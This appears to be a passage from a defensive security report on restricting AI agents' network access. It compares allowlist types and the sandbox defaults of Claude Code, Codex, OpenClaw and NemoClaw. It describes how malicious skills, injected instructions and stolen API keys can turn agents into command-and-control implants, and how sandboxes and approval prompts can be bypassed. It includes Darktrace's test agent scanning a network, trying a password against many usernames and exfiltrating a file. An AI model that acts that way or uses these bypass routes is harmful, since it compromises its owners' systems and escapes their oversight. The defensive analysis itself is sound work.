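| What the rule compares | Must the proxy decrypt the traffic? | Can it tell the company's account from a stranger's? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical address | No | No, and many websites can share one address |
| Domain name | No | Only if the service gives each customer a separate name |
| Path (the part of a web address after the domain) | Yes | Only if the path contains the account's name |
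| Method | Yes | No |
| Account | Yes, unless the service or the agent program enforces the rule | Yes |

If an agent has to read its company's code on GitHub, a rule that allows GitHub's domain also lets the agent read a page where a stranger has left instructions, as a researcher did with ChatGPT in October 2024. A path rule can limit the agent to the company's own projects, because GitHub puts the account's name in the web address. But many services use the same paths for every customer and identify the customer only by the key sent with the request.

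Chat services cause the same problem. If an owner allows Telegram so the agent can send reminders, a domain rule will also allow connections to a bot that an attacker has added, like the one in Zenity Labs' demonstration.

Rules that limit HTTP methods mainly restrict what data an agent can send out. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a read-only mode in OpenAI's Codex that permits only GET and two similar methods. It also disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose protocol for relaying connections, because the proxy can't inspect requests inside an encrypted tunnel to confirm that they only read data. Read-only access makes it harder to upload a folder of documents, but an agent can still use GET to fetch a command to delete files, and carrying out that command requires no upload.

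Only an account rule reliably separates the company's account from a stranger's. A proxy that decrypts traffic can enforce one by replacing whatever login a program sends with the company's own. Anthropic documents a related feature in Claude Code, where a command receives only a placeholder for a key and the proxy substitutes the real key on requests to approved hosts. This protects the owner's key but wouldn't by itself stop a skill from supplying a stranger's key.

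The agent program can also restrict which accounts can log in. OpenAI (2026) says that it ties its own staff's Codex logins to the company's workspace. This restriction presumably does not cover a separate program on the same machine that contacts OpenAI with another key.

OpenClaw and OpenAI differ on how far to trust domain names. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* advises against allowlists of names unless the owner fully trusts the system that translates them into addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes rules based on names, combined with a check that refuses names leading to private addresses, which it says reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Names seem a better basis than addresses for keeping an agent away from a stranger's server, since large services change their addresses often and an attacker seldom controls the address records of a well-known company.

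### Network restrictions in four agent products

The defaults range from no network restriction at all to no network access.

| Product | Outbound connections by default | Main exceptions once restricted | Who can widen the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No network limit, because the sandbox is off | Built-in web tools, MCP servers and hooks | The user, unless an administrator locks the list |
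| Codex on a user's machine | None for the commands it runs | Web search | The user, within any limits an administrator sets |
| OpenClaw | No network limit, because the sandbox is off and no proxy is set | The Gateway, and tools the owner lets run outside the sandbox | Whoever manages the host and the proxy |
| NemoClaw | A short list of destinations | Requests to the language model, which take a separate route | The operator, even while the agent is running |

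When Claude Code's sandbox is on, the allowlist starts empty and the user is prompted to approve each new host, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so an enrolled agent might still use it to contact its command-and-control server. Hooks, such as the one the project-init skill planted, run with the user's full access. With the sandbox on, however, project-init's script should not have been able to plant that hook, because sandboxed commands can't write to Claude Code's settings files.

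Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox in several ways. If a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, and on Windows the sandbox works only within the Linux subsystem. A settings file in a downloaded project can exempt certain commands, though these still go through the usual permission checks. An administrator can close most of these gaps by disabling the retry, locking the list of hosts and making Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox.

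Codex has the safer defaults, but it is easy to misconfigure. One switch gives commands network access, and a separate one turns on the proxy that limits which hosts they can reach. An owner who turns on only the first gives every command unrestricted network access. With both on, the list of permitted hosts starts empty, and a rule that blocks a host overrides one that allows it. Web search works separately, and by default it returns pages from a cache that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live.

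OpenClaw can send its own web traffic through a proxy, but the owner has to supply and configure it. Programs that the agent starts may bypass the proxy because the feature works inside OpenClaw's process, not in the operating system. According to OpenClaw, the proxy's own policy is therefore the actual security boundary, and OpenClaw can't verify whether that policy blocks the right destinations.

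The alternative is OpenClaw's container sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, Docker containers, the default type, have no network access. This blocks shells and tunnels that start inside the container, but it also blocks package installations. If the owner restores ordinary container networking to allow installations, the container gets general internet access with no allowlist. The Gateway stays outside the container in either case, so a check-in made by the Gateway itself could still succeed.

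Of the three products that leave some access open, NemoClaw blocks the most by default. Its initial allowlist includes ClawHub, so an agent can still install a malicious skill from there, but it can't reach the skill's own server without approval. According to OpenShell's April 2026 documentation, OpenShell by default only logs violations of its method and path rules and lets the traffic through until the operator switches to enforcement. Connections to unlisted hosts fail in both modes.

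A sandbox around the shell is better at stopping reverse shells and tunnels than check-ins, because an agent may be able to check in through a built-in web tool. To restrict both, an owner can run the whole agent program in a container or virtual machine and place the allowlist outside it. Anthropic recommends this for anyone who wants Claude Code's tools, hooks and MCP servers behind a single boundary.

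### Why strict allowlists are hard to live with

An agent that reads one mailbox and one calendar needs very few destinations, while a coding agent needs far more. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问* ("Agent internet access") lists 71 domains in a ready-made allowlist of common software sources for the cloud version of Codex. Some of them, such as github.com and gitlab.com, host pages and files from millions of people. A research agent may need different websites for every question.

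The usual compromise is to have a person approve each unfamiliar host. The proxy stops the first connection, the person decides whether to allow it, and the proxy saves the decision. This works without a complete list of hosts, but the person often has little information to base the decision on. An approval request in NemoClaw shows the host, port and program. An operator who sees tasks.example, 443 and curl can't tell whether the user's question or a line in HEARTBEAT.md led to the request.

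People also stop reading requests when there are many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In a controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work while the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

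Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the experiment used obviously dangerous commands, and an unfamiliar hostname is harder to judge, so it would be unwise to expect people to do much better when approving network connections.

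Many users avoid the requests by creating rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created such a rule, and many of the rules covered every program written in Python or JavaScript. In Claude Code's manual mode, a rule that matches a command also approves running it again outside the sandbox. A malicious script that fails to reach its server from inside the sandbox could therefore run again without network limits and connect without the user seeing a request.

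Giving each task its own profile reduces the number of decisions. A heartbeat profile might permit connections to the model provider, the mailbox and the calendar. A software installation profile might permit read-only access to a few package sources. A browsing profile could allow most websites but deny access to the user's accounts and prevent changes to context files. If a skill connected the browsing agent to a command-and-control server, the attacker could send it orders but would find little on the host to steal.

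In Codex's cloud version, a setup stage can use the internet to install software, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled access for that project. NemoClaw has three levels of access. The strictest allows only the initial list, the default adds package sources and an optional search service, and the most open adds Slack, Telegram and similar services. OpenClaw lets each agent have its own sandbox settings, so an owner could create one agent for mail and another for browsing.

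Someone who knows what a task needs has to write its profile, and profiles go out of date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason. Approval at first contact is better for discovering which hosts a new task uses, and NVIDIA recommends it for exploratory work. But NVIDIA warns that each approval widens the running sandbox's policy, and in OpenShell the approvals last until the operator deletes and recreates the sandbox.

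A sensible arrangement is to allow approvals during a short trial, with trusted skills and no valuable accounts, and then limit connections to a fixed profile of the hosts that proved necessary. Refusals should then be rare enough for the owner to investigate each one. For OpenAI's own staff, Codex can reach expected destinations freely, can't reach some that the company has ruled out, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains.

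Claude Code's auto mode can limit network approvals to a single command. Claude lists the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, a second model reviews the list together with the command, and the approved hosts are open only to that command while it runs. The next check-in would therefore need another review. In tests, the second model missed 7 per cent of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had improved it. Those tests didn't measure how often it would approve a heartbeat that claims to look for updates.

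### What happened when firewalls blocked a botnet's tunnels

A 2026 case gives some evidence of how an attacker responds to blocking. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro, analyses 200 session logs of a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to run a small botnet. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and had access to its patient database. The compromised machines were ordinary office computers, and the only agent involved was the attacker's.

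The infected computers had been connecting to the attacker through Cloudflare tunnels. Firewalls and antivirus software began to block the tunnels, so on March 23 he had Gemini set up a different system. The computers now sent ordinary encrypted web requests to his server every five seconds to fetch commands. TrendAI says such traffic is very hard to distinguish from a visit to a website, apart from its regular timing.

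The new server was running six minutes after he gave the instruction, but moving his victims to it took longer. About an hour and a half later, after a break, he learned that none had connected, and Gemini did not confirm their return until 2 hours and 40 minutes after the start. Gemini did all the debugging, and the instructions for repeating the move fit in a few pages, so blocking the tunnels delayed him by an afternoon at most.

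The blocking in this case targeted a recognisable kind of connection. A default-deny policy would have blocked the web requests too, because the attacker's new server would not have been on a dental clinic's allowlist. Allowing only read requests would have been a poor substitute, because the infected computers fetched their commands with GET and used another method only to return the results. The attacker could still have sent them commands.

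TrendAI recommends removing the attacker's server, blocking connections on the victim's network, and continuing to monitor for attempts to reconnect. A blocklist of known bad addresses would quickly go out of date if the attacker can rebuild a server in minutes. An allowlist works without knowing the new address, but it would push such an attacker towards services the victim already permits.

### Orders inside a permitted AI service

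In November 2026, the security company Darktrace showed that an attacker can send commands through a permitted AI service. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the laboratory test, in which both the commands and the stolen data passed through Anthropic's service, at the address Claude Code normally contacts to use its model. A domain rule can't block that address without disabling the agent.

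The attacker had to break into the developer's computer and find Claude credentials there before he could use the service in this way. A malicious skill could give him that access, since stealing credentials is one of the most common things such skills do. Darktrace found no flaw in Anthropic's platform and has not seen criminals use the technique. It tested only one platform, so the result doesn't show how many others would allow it.

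The first defence is to limit what a stolen credential can do. In the test, a standard API key gave access to the storage feature that carried the commands, while a login through OAuth, which issues limited tokens instead of a permanent key, did not. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends OAuth or a company's central login system where possible, and otherwise short-lived keys that allow only what the task requires. An attacker could also take over an OAuth session, but he thinks that is harder.

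Keeping the model key away from the agent is even safer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, runs the agent's tools in a sandbox that has no model key and blocks outbound connections by default. A trusted program outside the sandbox contacts the model with a short-lived token. OpenShell similarly adds the provider's key outside the sandbox. A skill that searched either sandbox for the model key wouldn't find it, though it could still misuse other secrets the owner had put there.

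Path rules can help when a provider offers storage and models at the same address. For example, NemoClaw's initial rules for NVIDIA's own AI service permit only requests to the model and to the list of models. Such a rule should block commands and stolen files sent through the service's other features, but it would need revising whenever the agent legitimately needed one of those features.

These limits must be set where the attacker can't change them. In Darktrace's test, the attacker controlled the computer and started Claude Code with its confirmation requests turned off. The attacker could probably also have ignored restrictions that depended on the user's settings. A proxy on another machine, with its own copy of the key and a separate list, would have been harder to bypass.

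The provider's logs can show activity that the network's owner can't see. According to Bazalgette, exposure depends partly on whether the customer can see what someone writes to the provider's storage. A company choosing an agent platform should therefore ask whether the platform logs stored text and uploaded files as well as conversations with the model, and whether it records which key made each change. OpenAI's arrangement for its own staff helps here, because tying Codex to the company's workspace also puts Codex's activity into logs that the company can search.

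Someone has to compare those logs with what happened on the host. Darktrace advises recording which programs an agent starts and how much data it exchanges with the provider, then checking for behaviour that is unusual for that agent. Claude Code normally runs tools and contacts Anthropic, but unusual command options or far more outbound data than usual would be reasons to investigate.

The test agent also explored the simulated company's internal network, tried a password with about 190 usernames and copied a one-gigabyte file, which it then uploaded to Anthropic's servers. The company's login server and file server could have recorded the internal activity even if the outbound traffic looked ordinary. Blocking the agent's host from internal machines it didn't need would have stopped some of these steps, and few agents that write code or answer email have reason to contact a login server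 about so many usernames.
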